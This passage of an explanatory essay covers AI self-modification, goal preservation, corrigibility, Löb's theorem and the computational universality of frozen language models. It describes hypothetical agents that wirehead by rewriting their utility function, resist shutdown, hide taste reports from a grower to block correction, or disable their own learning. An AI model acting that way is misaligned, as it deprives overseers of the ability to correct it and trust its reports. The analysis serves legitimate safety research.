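
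### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues removed the tie-breaking rule and asked more generally which agents keep their goals. In the version of their model from the previous section, each action selects the next policy. In a second version, each action selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy optimal for that function. In both versions the agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates its power. A proof that such an agent won't misuse this power also covers agents with less power.

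Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with "return 1" by typing a certain command. The new function gives every situation the highest possible score.

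The agent's decision depends on which utility function it uses to score future steps and which policy it expects to be making the moves. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it is trying to win but would earn 0.1 per step if it no longer cared about winning. A constant amount per step then adds up to ten times that amount. The agent can make one last good move as it types the command.

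| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping its goal | Value of "return 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | current | current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | current | future | 6 | 1.5 |

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. After the command, every step scores 1, so the total is 10, the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, setting the utility function to 1 is optimal after any history and in any environment. They consider this a real danger because many AI systems come from reinforcement learning, and they argue that an agent built to optimise its momentary utility at every step has an incentive to make this change. They leave open the details that determine what happens next. The agent may be indifferent to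 being switched off, or it may act only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, in which case it could be very hard to stop.

An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all future actions, even if it modifies itself. The corresponding theorem therefore states that a modification never affects the value an ignorant agent assigns. The agent has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, so it may damage itself by accident. Agents that assume their actions cannot affect themselves are usually of this kind. Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents too, because his rule has agents leave themselves unmodified when the values are tied, and for ignorant agents they are always tied.

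A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts that its future self will act on the new one. It expects typing the command to yield 0.6 from the last good move, then 0.1 per step from a player who doesn't care, which adds 0.9 after discounting. The total is 1.5, so it doesn't type the command. Omohundro's chess robot is an agent of this kind. Everitt and colleagues conclude that his argument works only for agents that both foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their current utility function.

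### What a realistic agent will change

If the first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then every policy the agent later adopts is optimal by the first policy's utility function, whatever the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues prove this by induction. If today's policy is optimal, tomorrow's must be too, because today's policy chooses it. If tomorrow's policy would do worse than the best available after some possible observation, today's policy could have scored strictly higher by choosing a better one, so it would not have been optimal. The same reasoning applies to each day after that.

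The agent may still rewrite itself in any way that doesn't lower its expected utility, which Everitt and colleagues count as an advantage. Their theorem shows that the designer doesn't need to make the utility function penalise self-modification. Such a penalty might also apply to a rewrite that gave the same behaviour with less computing time, and it would be hard to list all the good exceptions.

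The agent may even replace its utility function. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one that policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The chess agent could replace the goal of winning with the goal of doing whatever its current policy would do, and it would play the same games. So the theorem protects performance as measured by the original goal, but allows the goal written in the program to change. An inspector who found a different utility function there would need more evidence to tell whether anything had gone wrong.

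The theorem also covers only the path that the agent actually takes. Suppose the agent always opens by moving the pawn in front of its queen. It loses nothing by adopting a policy that plays terribly in games that began with the king's pawn, because it will never be in such a game. This is harmless in the model, but it would matter if somebody copied the modified program onto another machine and started it halfway through a different game. The original program might have coped, but the theorem does not imply that its replacement would.

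Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that the result holds only with probability one and not in every case. The difference is probably slight, because in both papers the agent gives every observation some positive probability. If the set of possible observations is finite, every finite sequence of them also has positive probability, so a result that holds with probability one cannot fail on any of these sequences.

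A larger gap is that the agent could reprogram the chessboard to show wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule this out, because the agent's utility function stays the same and only its input changes. Omohundro describes a similar problem with a robot whose goal is to maximize the number in a register that counts its wins. The robot would increase the number directly instead of playing chess. It would also protect this goal from change, which would make the designer's mistake permanent.

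The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each of its actions will affect its own program. The chess agent knows what the command does, but a rover driving towards a rock may not know that the collision will damage its computer. In that respect, the rover is closer to an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues call for a model in which the agent has to learn these consequences.

### Resistance to correction

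A realistic agent refuses to damage its goal because it scores the future with its current utility function. For the same reason, it will resist its designers if they want to correct a mistake in that function. Suppose the greenhouse controller's utility function counts kilograms of fruit, and the grower discovers that the tomatoes have no flavor and wants the controller to value sugar content instead. By its current function, the controller expects a utility of 100 if nothing changes and 70 if it grows sweeter fruit. If it can hide the taste reports from her, and doing so lowers its utility by 5, it prefers to hide them because it expects 95 that way and only 70 if she reads them.

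The formal model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so this resistance isn't part of the theorem. The resistance follows from how the agent scores any future, including one in which somebody else changes its program. If the grower's only alternative is to switch the controller off, which scores 0, the controller will accept the correction, which scores 70. But it would prefer a future in which she can't reach the switch.

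Forbidding the controller to rewrite itself wouldn't solve this problem. A locked agent would still compare 95 with 70 if its world model included the grower and the change she is about to make. A simpler controller that models neither itself nor the possibility of being reprogrammed wouldn't resist, but only because it can't predict the correction.

Preventing an agent from rewriting itself does help with two other problems that Everitt and colleagues list. Some designers want an agent to learn its utility function gradually from people. If each lesson changes the function, a realistic agent has a reason to make itself stop learning, because it judges the future by its present function, and that future looks best if the function is never replaced. Exploration raises a similar problem, since a rule that makes the agent occasionally try an unpromising action will usually lower its expected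 utility, and a realistic agent may therefore delete the rule. If the agent can't rewrite itself, the rule stays even when the planner would score higher without it.

In their 2026 paper on agents that remain teachable, Wang and colleagues describe a less direct way for correction to fail. An agent that controls what it can represent, how it updates and which edits it accepts could keep performing well in the short term while human feedback had less and less effect on it, even if it never opposed its designers.

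One response, described in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is to give the agent a goal that leads it to accept updates to that goal. The design must also avoid the opposite error, because an agent that no longer protects its goal might begin to change it deliberately. A test for this second error caps the value the agent expects if its goal changes at the value it expects if the goal stays the same. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal was giving the agent a reason to tamper with it. For the hedonistic chess player, the cap would lower the value of typing the command from 10 to 6, so typing it would no longer be better than playing on. The paper also defines a *recursively corrigible* goal, which leads the agent to accept updates and to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too. Without the second condition, an agent might accept every correction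 itself and still build another agent that accepted none.

### When the planner makes mistakes

All of these results assume a planner that always finds the action with the highest expected utility. Tětek and colleagues instead studied an *ε-optimizer*, an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the most an agent can collect is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives up at most a thousandth of that maximum.

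If the agent can rewrite itself, the shortfall may grow. Tětek and colleagues compare the policy that the agent has adopted by step *t* with the policy it started with. From step *t* onwards, the expected loss can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

A loss of δ that begins at step *t* is worth only γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to the first step. An ε-optimizer can lose at most ε in total, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. It can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the most the agent can lose from any step onward.

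With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can plan from the first step to become useless at step 67. It would lose all the reward it could get from then on, which is worth 10 at step 67 but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095, at step 1. This loss is less than ε, so it is within the agent's allowance. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does this with a chain of policies, each of which names the next. The first 66 choose the good action and the rest choose the bad one.

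The result is very different for an agent that plans perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs. Suppose that for every history and action, the probability it gives to any set of possible observations is off by at most ε. Its loss is then at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which doesn't depend on *t*. With the same numbers, this comes to 20 − 18.35, or about 1.65.

| Step | Largest loss from a planner error of 0.01 | Largest loss from a belief error of 0.01 |
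|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 1.65 |

An agent with wrong beliefs may approve a bad rewrite, but it judges the rewrite with the same beliefs it uses to choose ordinary actions. It never adopts a policy that looks worse to it than its current one, so rewriting adds nothing to the harm its beliefs would cause anyway. The same is true of a slightly wrong utility function. If each step's utility is off by at most ε = 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2, with or without self-modification. Planner errors, however, can compound through rewriting, because a planner that makes a small mistake may select a worse planner.

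The two columns measure different things, though. In the first, 0.01 is the total utility that the planner may waste. In the second, it is an error in probability that the agent can make again at every step. Until step 50, the belief error has the larger maximum loss, and some agents come close to it. Belief errors can therefore be ruinous even without compounding. Suppose a controller believes that each of two valve settings carries a 1% daily risk of killing the crop for good, when one is perfectly safe and the other carries a 2% risk. It has no reason to prefer either, so it may always use the dangerous one and lose about 1.5 out of a maximum utility of 10. If γ is 0.99, the maximum rises to 100 and the loss from the same mistake rises to about 66.

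A fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop trying at step 67, so the loss can occur without rewriting. The comparison favours fixed agents because a fixed planner recomputes its choice at every step. If its error never exceeds 0.01, its choice at step 67 is still within 0.01 of the best by its own beliefs. An agent that rewrites itself may no longer have a planner that good by then.

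If the discount factor expresses what people really care about, they have no reason to mind, because the whole loss, discounted to the first step, is worth only 0.01. But designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power. Tětek and colleagues argue that self-modification then becomes a serious problem. Heavier discounting makes it worse. With ε still at 0.01, the bound reaches its maximum at step 29 if γ is 0.8, but only at step 918 if γ is 0.99.

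These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Their agent can wait until step 67 to fail because nothing limits how it uses its allowance, whereas a real planner's mistakes might be scattered at random and partly cancel out. The bound on planner error can also hide large losses, because it averages over what the agent might observe. An agent may plan to act as badly as possible after an observation with probability 0.001. It then loses 9 whenever the observation occurs, but only 0.009 on average, which is within its allowance. An agent that knew its planner was unreliable might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but it would have to use that same planner to decide how reluctant to be.

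The model also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, which a physical machine may not have, and it leaves out human correction. Tětek and colleagues prove an inequality that suggests how much correction could achieve. Wherever the original program is still within ε of the best, replacing the current program with it loses at most ε and may gain much more. In their chain of policies, an operator who restored the first policy at step 67 would get another 66 good steps, and she could repeat this indefinitely if the agent let her.

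## Why an agent struggles to prove a rewritten version safe

A planner that makes small mistakes may approve a rewrite that makes larger ones. One protection is to let an agent rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind. But there are limits to what a program can prove about a later program that reasons in the same way.

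### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It generates pairs, each containing code to rewrite the program and a candidate proof, until it finds a proof of the *target theorem*. This theorem states that running the code now would give higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then runs the code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

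Every proof starts from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. The builders supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the utility function (including the penalty for using computing time) and whatever they know about the environment. In the greenhouse, one axiom might specify which bit in memory opens the valve, and another how much a kilogram of ripe fruit adds to the score.

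The target theorem is true only if making a rewrite now is better than leaving the program alone and continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the controller would score 100 if it kept its present program forever, and it has found a rewrite that would score 120. If it searched for one more day, it would find a rewrite that would score 150, minus 5 for the delay. Leaving the program alone today would therefore score 145, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best of the relevant ones, given its axioms and resources. But to prove the theorem, the machine has to prove something about what its own proof searcher would find later.

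Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some contrived environments it would never prove a target theorem. This doesn't worry him, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, since people often adopt better software after testing it, without proving anything. Some later self-improving systems, such as the one in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also use benchmark tests instead of proof. The machine may also have to ignore some ordinary rewrites, including one that barely changes how it reasons.

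### Choices that the agent can't foresee

Suppose the greenhouse controller considers replacing its planner, which looks three days ahead, with one that looks three weeks ahead. To find out exactly how much water the new planner will give on 9 July, the controller would have to do the three-week calculation itself. If it could do that, it would hardly need the new planner, so it has to judge the new planner without knowing what that planner will do.

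The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up this problem in the 2010s. In *Vingean Reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, explains why this reasoning must be abstract: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Standard expected utility theory doesn't reflect this, because an ideal maximiser works out the best action in every later situation before it chooses the first one, so nothing its successor does could surprise it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore used formal proofs as their model of abstract reasoning, although they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

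The earlier paper *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how this works in a very simple agent. The agent has a *fallback*, a default action such as "one litre per plant", and a *suggester*, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose a different action if it also supplies a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it isn't.

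The builder can show that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, in expectation, without knowing anything about the suggester. The agent takes either the fallback or an action proven to be at least as good, and whatever the agent's proof system proves is true. This argument doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, so it should work equally well for a successor whose actions nobody can foresee. The controller could then approve a successor with a much better suggester, as long as the successor's fallback was no worse than the controller's.

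### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

The controller can't use the builder's argument, and explaining why requires some terms from logic. A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A statement is *provable* in the system if it can be derived in finitely many steps. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. The standard example is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, in which nearly all of mathematics can be formalized.

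Let *T* be the system in which the controller and its successor both check proofs, and write □*P* for "*P* is provable in *T*". To approve the successor, the controller has to prove three things in *T*:

1. The successor will take either its fallback or an action that *T* proves to be at least as good as the fallback.
2. If *T* proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is. In symbols, □*P* → *P*, where *P* is the statement that this action is at least as good.
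3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its fallback.

The first step poses no problem, because the controller can read the successor's source code. The second step is the builder's claim that whatever *T* proves is true. The builder could believe this without proof, but the controller has to prove it inside *T*.

Löb's theorem (1955) states that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. It has a short proof using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

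Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and let *T*⁺ be *T* with "not *P*" added as an axiom. Then *T*⁺ proves that *P* is not provable in *T*. If *T* can't prove *P*, adding "not *P*" to it creates no contradiction, so *T*⁺ has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, *T*⁺ must be inconsistent. Therefore "not *P*" contradicts what *T* can prove, which means *T* proves *P*.

Let *P* be "giving no water in July is at least as good as giving one litre a day". The controller doesn't know what its successor will do, so the second step has to cover every possible action, including this one. If *T* proves □*P* → *P* for this action, Löb's theorem implies that *T* proves *P*, so the controller would accept a month without water. The same holds for every other action, so *T* would prove that the fallback is the worst policy, as Fallenstein and Soares point out.

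The controller could limit the second step to actions that *T* proves are good. But then it would have to find the proof for each action itself before it could trust the successor's proof, and the successor was supposed to save it this work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *T* may be sound and the successor safe, but the controller can't prove the successor safe by this argument.

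### A chain of three successors

The simplest workaround in the tiling paper gives each successor a weaker system than its predecessor. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. *T*₁ is ZFC plus, for every statement *P*, the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *P*, then *P* is true." *T*₂ adds the same axioms about *T*₁, and *T*₃ adds them about *T*₂. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because no system in the series has these axioms about itself. If the greenhouse controller starts with *T*₃, its successor uses *T*₂, the next uses *T*₁, and the one after that uses *T*₀.

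| Program | System it uses | Can it approve the next program? |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | *T*₃ | yes, because *T*₃ includes the axiom that *T*₂'s theorems are true |
| First successor | *T*₂ | yes, because *T*₂ includes the same axiom about *T*₁ |
| Second successor | *T*₁ | yes, because *T*₁ includes the same axiom about *T*₀ |
| Third successor | *T*₀ | no, because *T*₀ has no such axiom |

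After three rewrites, the controller can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares start from *T*₇ and get seven rewrites. The builder has to choose the number in advance, and a rewrite that saves only a second of computing time uses up a level just as a complete redesign does. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, *T*₁ proves that ZFC is consistent, which *T*₀ can't do. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution particularly satisfactory, though they think it may lead to better ones.

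### Why the agent can't simply be given more trust

A designer can't safely supply the missing trust by giving *T* an axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true. Logicians know how to construct such a system, but by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares also explain the problem without formal logic, in what they call the *procrastination paradox*.

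In their example, an agent has to press a button and doesn't care when. The greenhouse equivalent could be flushing the water pipes, which the controller has to do but can do on any day. Every morning the controller either flushes the pipes or waits. If it waits, it will be running the same program in the same situation tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either flush the pipes or have found a proof that they will get flushed later. It concludes that the pipes will get flushed either way, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every morning, so it never flushes the pipes.

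A controller that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't prove that tomorrow's proof will be correct, so it flushes the pipes today. The limitation that prevents it from approving a harmless rewrite also prevents it from postponing the job forever. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let the controller approve the rewrite without letting it postpone the job forever. This is hard. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the paradox affected two separate attempts to avoid the obstacle. In one of these, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced proofs with probabilities.

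### Partial answers

One of the better results uses an infinite series of sound systems in which the trust runs in the opposite direction. Each *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is right about any statement that some property holds at every time step, provided a computer can check the property for any given step. An agent can therefore move up the series and justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares give "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" as an example of such a property.

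They use discounting to extend this to expected utility. If utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step and the steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, then everything after the tenth step can change the total by at most 1/512. Comparing two infinite futures therefore becomes a series of comparisons between finite ones, each of which a computer can check if the utilities are computable. But "the pipes get flushed some day" is not in the class, because no finite period without a flush would prove it false. The method can support a promise that something bad never happens, but it can support a promise that something good eventually happens only if the goal sets a deadline or discounts the future.

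*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. No efficient betting strategy could win an unlimited amount against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the inductor estimates the probability of *P* on the assumption that next year it will give *P* a probability above 0.9. The paper proves that the inductor's estimate today will be about 0.9 or higher. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this form of self-trust, because the inductor doesn't treat its later beliefs as certain to be true.

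The result holds only in the limit, and it doesn't establish how long the inductor must run for a particular question. It also concerns the inductor's trust in its own later probabilities, which doesn't settle whether an agent considering a rewrite should hand its decisions to a different program.

More recent work starts from programming languages instead of agents. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a system should be free to modify itself as long as every modification comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Anyone, including a language model, may propose the change and its proof. In one of her examples, a system modifies its own interpreter, the program that runs other programs. It may add a rule that treats a number in front of other numbers as multiplication, so that "2 3 4" gives 24, because existing programs still produce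 the same results. The checker rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because no proof exists that this preserves the results of existing programs. The system can also modify the rules for accepting changes, but only through another checkpoint one level up.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle by keeping the trusted checker separate from the system that changes. A related program, *climber*, applies the same approach to logical strength, adding new axioms to a theory only if an independent system certifies that they are sound. The theory therefore gets stronger with each step instead of weaker. Neither program has to prove that its own checker is trustworthy, so people still have to vouch for the checker. The task in Amin's example is also easier than the Gödel machine's. Whether a rewrite preserves what old programs do depends on the code, whereas a proof that it will grow more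 tomatoes also depends on the axioms about tomatoes.

### What a fixed agent is spared

The greenhouse controller in its original form never has to approve a rewrite, so it doesn't need to prove that its own proof system is sound. Its builder can argue once, from outside, that the design is safe, using stronger assumptions than the controller has.

But a fixed agent that plans ahead still has to predict its own later choices. Suppose the controller can open the vents tonight for a score of 7, or wait until morning, when the best setting will score 10 and a poor one will score 2. The value of waiting depends on which setting it will choose. AIXI assumes that it will act optimally later, and its design doesn't require it to justify this. An ordinary controller that makes the same assumption values waiting at 10. If it actually finds the best setting only half the time and otherwise picks the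 poor one, waiting is worth 6 on average, which is less than the 7 it would get by opening the vents tonight.

The procrastination paradox can also arise in an agent whose code never changes. If flushing the pipes is worth 10 on any day, a controller that trusts itself to flush them later also values waiting at 10. If it breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it will wait every day. Deducting 0.01 for each day's delay would solve this, but the designer would have to think to include the deduction in the utility function.

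Löb's theorem can even lead an agent to misjudge the choice it is making now. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it can prove that taking five leads to more money than taking ten, it takes five. Otherwise it takes ten.

Let *P* be the statement "if I take five dollars, I get five dollars, and if I take ten, I get nothing". Suppose *P* is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the five dollars, which makes the first half of *P* true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*.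 It then takes the five dollars, and more thinking or learning wouldn't correct the mistake.

The greenhouse controller avoids this because its planner treats the tap setting as a free variable and its world model contains only plants, water and light. A controller that learned enough about its surroundings to include its own program in the world model might lose this protection, even though its algorithms had not changed.

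## Learned content that works like a new program

Probably the strongest objection to relying on fixed algorithms is that an agent could learn a new planner or inference rule while its code stayed the same. An interpreter can run any other program without changing itself, and an agent could do likewise if its world model is rich enough to hold programs. A controller that learns about its own program is a special case of this problem.

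A laptop's processor carries out the same kinds of instruction throughout its life. An engineer who understood the processor perfectly still couldn't tell whether the laptop was about to play chess or send spam, because that depends on what is in its memory.

### A planner made of stored rules

Suppose the greenhouse controller has a notebook in its memory and runs a fixed loop. The loop finds the first rule in the notebook whose condition is true, carries it out, and starts again. A rule can read or write notes, look up a forecast in the world model, or set the tap. At first the only rule is "if the leaves have wilted, give three litres". By midsummer the controller's learning procedure has replaced it with these:

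1. If it is morning and the notes are blank, write down one litre as both the current setting and the best setting.
2. If the current setting is below four litres, raise it by one litre and look up the forecast yield. If the forecast is higher than the one for the best setting, make this the best setting.
3. If the current setting is four litres, give the best setting, clear the notes and wait until tomorrow.

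If the forecast yields for one to four litres are 6, 7, 8 and 5 kilograms, the rules give three litres. Together the rules form a planner, although nobody wrote one into the loop. If "leaf greenness" replaces "yield" in the second rule, and the greenness forecasts are 5, 6, 7 and 9, the rules give four litres. The controller then has a planner with a different goal, although its code has not changed.

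The stored rules can still do only what the loop permits, so the builder's proof about the four-litre cap still holds. Similarly, a web page can display a convincing imitation of a browser, but the real browser still controls the computer's files. The builder could also keep some outputs away from the stored rules. When the grower asks how likely the plants are to be thirsty, the program could read the number directly from the world model instead of using the rules to generate an answer. The rules could then distort the answer only by corrupting the world model.

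However, phishing pages deceive people without breaking the browser. A rule that can send the grower messages may be able to deceive the grower without any other access. An agent that can start programs on other machines is even less confined.

In a 2026 paper on teachable agents, Wang and colleagues list an agent's memory separately from its update rule and the hypotheses it can represent. The greenhouse notebook shows why this separation may not last, since a rule stored in memory can take over the role of any other component.

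### Checking each entry first

A defender of fixed algorithms might let the agent build up a database of reasoning methods, with a filter that admits only valid ones. The filter would accept "estimate the probability of P and, if it is at least 0.9, estimate the probability of Q given P" but reject "set the probability of P to 0". The agent could become much more capable as the database grew, without changing its own code.

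A skeptic can reply that a database this tidy wouldn't be enough, because an agent that learns as people do has to write procedures and later think with them. The language it writes them in would have to be *Turing-complete*, meaning able to express any computation, given enough memory. The database would then fill with program fragments that call one another, and a fragment several layers down might begin to work towards a goal of its own. Turing-completeness can also arise unplanned. Attackers have run programs of their choice on other people's computers by chaining together fragments of an already installed standard library.

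The defender can argue that a filter for reasoning methods could work like a mathematical proof checker, which rejects every invalid proof, however clever. A proof checker doesn't need to understand the proof, because it only compares the form of each line with a short list of permitted steps. A filter could likewise confirm that an entry uses only permitted operations, never writes directly to a probability, and contains no loop without a limit. These are *syntactic* properties, which a program can check from the text of the entry.

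Well-formed entries can still produce bad results when the agent combines them. The method in the defender's example treats P as settled when its probability reaches 0.9. Suppose the agent applies this method to a chain of ten statements, where the first has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has a probability of 0.9 if the one before it is true. Each step meets the 0.9 threshold, but the probability that all ten statements are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

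The filter would need to check what entries do, and Rice's theorem (1953) limits such checks. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs in a Turing-complete language have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program in that language whether it has the property.

Suppose the greenhouse tap has no cap, and a filter can always determine whether an entry will ever order more than four litres. Take any program *M* that orders no water, and write the entry "run *M* and, when it finishes, order ten litres". This entry orders too much water if and only if *M* finishes, so the filter could determine whether any such program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such filter can exist.

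The defender still has several options under Rice's theorem. A filter can reject every entry it can't verify, though it will lose some good ones. It can also require a proof with each entry, as in Amin's self-modifying interpreter. The builder can restrict the language so that every entry finishes within a set number of steps, or she can cap the tap instead of trying to predict what the entries will order. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memories are finite, but even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to check one by one.

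None of these measures stops the planner that maximises greenness. It uses only permitted operations, has no unlimited loop and finishes after a few steps. A filter that accepts the planner for yield would accept this one too, unless the filter had a list of quantities that a search may maximise. A learned entry could get around such a list by calculating greenness from other quantities under another name. The defender's larger difficulty is that nobody has defined "works towards a different goal" precisely enough for a filter to test for it.

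### Frozen language models as general-purpose computers

A language model reads a text and predicts what comes next, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually freeze its weights before people use it. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Schuurmans (2023) notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so it can't carry out some algorithms. He shows that adding an external memory removes this limit.

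In Schuurmans's design, the memory is a dictionary that stores pieces of text under names. One entry always holds the next prompt. A short, fixed program fetches this prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to, and passes it to the model. The program then searches the model's answer for assignments such as "set *x* to 1", stores the new values, and fetches the next prompt. It stops when the prompt is the word "halt". Schuurmans limited this program to little more than matching patterns in text, so that it couldn't be the source of the extra computing power.

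Schuurmans used this setup to simulate a *universal Turing machine*. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, by following a table of rules, and a universal one can simulate every other. The machine he chose has 15 states and 2 symbols. For example, if it reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0, moves right and enters state B. One of the states does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 cases to check instead of 30. He gave all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, and it answered each correctly. Every step of any computation is one of these cases, so the simulation is correct for computations of any length.

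The result assumes unlimited memory and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Schuurmans met the second condition by turning off random sampling. The model's behaviour was also brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so he rewrote them all without the "otherwise".

The outer program arguably still did some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes both the outer program and the external memory by having the model process a string of text longer than its window. At each step, the model reads the symbols in the window and adds its output to the end of the string, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The string therefore works like a queue, in which the model can bring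 any symbol back to the front after enough steps.

This arrangement matches a *Lag system*, a model of computation from 1963. Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols that simulates the same universal machine. They found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly. They assume that the string can grow without limit, that the model never chooses at random, and that it can sometimes produce two symbols in one step. The construction is extremely slow. Moving the simulated tape head one cell to the right takes on the order of *n*³ steps for a string of *n* symbols, or about a million steps when *n* is 100.

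Both papers show that a model whose weights can't change can still run a new algorithm. Any limits a frozen model has must therefore come from the size of its memory, the time available and the reliability of each step. But in both papers, people wrote the prompts that made the model behave like a computer. Neither result shows that a model would write such a program for itself, or run one reliably on a real task.

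### Learning inside the context window

In ordinary use, a frozen model picks up new rules from examples in its prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Schuurmans mentions that putting related questions and answers before a new question makes the model's answer considerably more accurate. Suppose the prompt lists the vents as shut at 16 and 18 degrees and open at 24 and 27, followed by a question about 25 degrees. The model will probably answer "open". If the examples were reversed, it would probably answer "shut", with the same weights.

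The examples are part of the agent's world model, and the weights contain the inference rule that turns them into a forecast. Training produced this rule, and nobody knows in detail how it works.

An agent's context window empties when a session ends, so developers often give the agent a permanent store of notes and have it retrieve a few relevant ones for each new task. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that people overestimate how much such an agent has learned. They compare it to a person who benefits from a lesson written in a diary only by looking it up, since without its notes the agent is exactly as competent as it was on the first day.

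They also prove a limit on what the notes can achieve. Suppose a grower has 100 treatments, such as fertilisers and pruning methods, and wants an agent to predict the effect of any two together. There are 4,950 pairs. The agent answers correctly for pairs in its notes, but for other pairs its accuracy is at most α, however many examples it has in its window. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, it needs notes on at least

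(1 − δ − α)/(1 − α)

of all pairs. If α is 0.6 and the target is 95%, the fraction is 0.875, or more than 4,300 pairs. If a simple rule determines how treatments combine, a learner that updates its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on the complexity of the rule.

The universality results imply that a universal machine could run any learning algorithm stored in its memory. The theorem is consistent with this because it depends on an assumption about α. If the frozen model can work out the rule from the examples in its window, α rises to the target and the theorem no longer applies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that in experiments, notes work better on some tasks and retraining on others. An agent with frozen weights may therefore be slow to learn in an unfamiliar domain, but it could still run any algorithm.

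### A search that arises inside the learner

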